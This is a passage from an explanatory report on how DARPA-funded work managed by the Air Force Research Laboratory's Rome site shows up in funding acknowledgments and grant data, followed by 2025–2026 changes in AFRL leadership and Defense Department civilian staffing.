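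Acknowledgments are also incomplete. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract funding details from papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Only 15.3% of the 6,517 papers, from 2022 to 2024, identified a funder and its country. Of the 998 papers with a known type of funding, 848 listed support from a government, 291 from a company and 102 from a foundation, and some listed more than one type.

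Counting articles by department removes the double credit but hides Rome's share. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. federal agencies cited in the funding acknowledgement section of S&E articles* (2026) counts 179,833 articles from 2002 to 2022, across all fields of science, that acknowledge Defense Department funding. That total combines DARPA, the Air Force and every other defense funder.

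Counts of awards can also credit the Air Force with DARPA's priorities. An analysis of US government grants by Georgetown University's CSET found that the Army, Navy and Air Force appeared to give AI a higher priority than other agencies did, with about a quarter of each service's grants going to it. If the data list each grant under the office that signed it, some of this apparent Air Force priority could be DARPA's. To measure Rome's role fairly, a researcher would have to count each award number once and record the source of the money separately from the office that managed it.

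### Changes in 2025 and 2026

DARPA still listed the Air Force among its usual contracting agents in its 2025 guidance for small businesses, so the arrangement lasted at least until then. Brigadier General Douglas Wickert has since succeeded Brigadier General Jason Bartolomei as commander of the Air Force Research Laboratory (Edwards, June 2026, *Brig. Gen. Douglas Wickert Takes Helm of AFRL*). The commander oversees the whole laboratory, including Rome, but a new commander doesn't by itself change the work for DARPA.

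Staffing could matter more. The Defense Department eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly 10% of the total, and a watchdog found that it had failed to assess the effects (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). According to another study, slow hiring, security clearance backlogs and a shortage of money for laboratory buildings have held back military research (Peck, 2026, *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds*).

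These findings cover the whole department, and Rome may have lost more or less than the average. Duchak counted 363 civilian scientists and engineers and 326 other civilian professionals there in 2013. A shortage of engineers would leave fewer people to follow DARPA's projects, while a shortage of contracting staff would probably mean longer waits for awards DARPA had already decided to fund.
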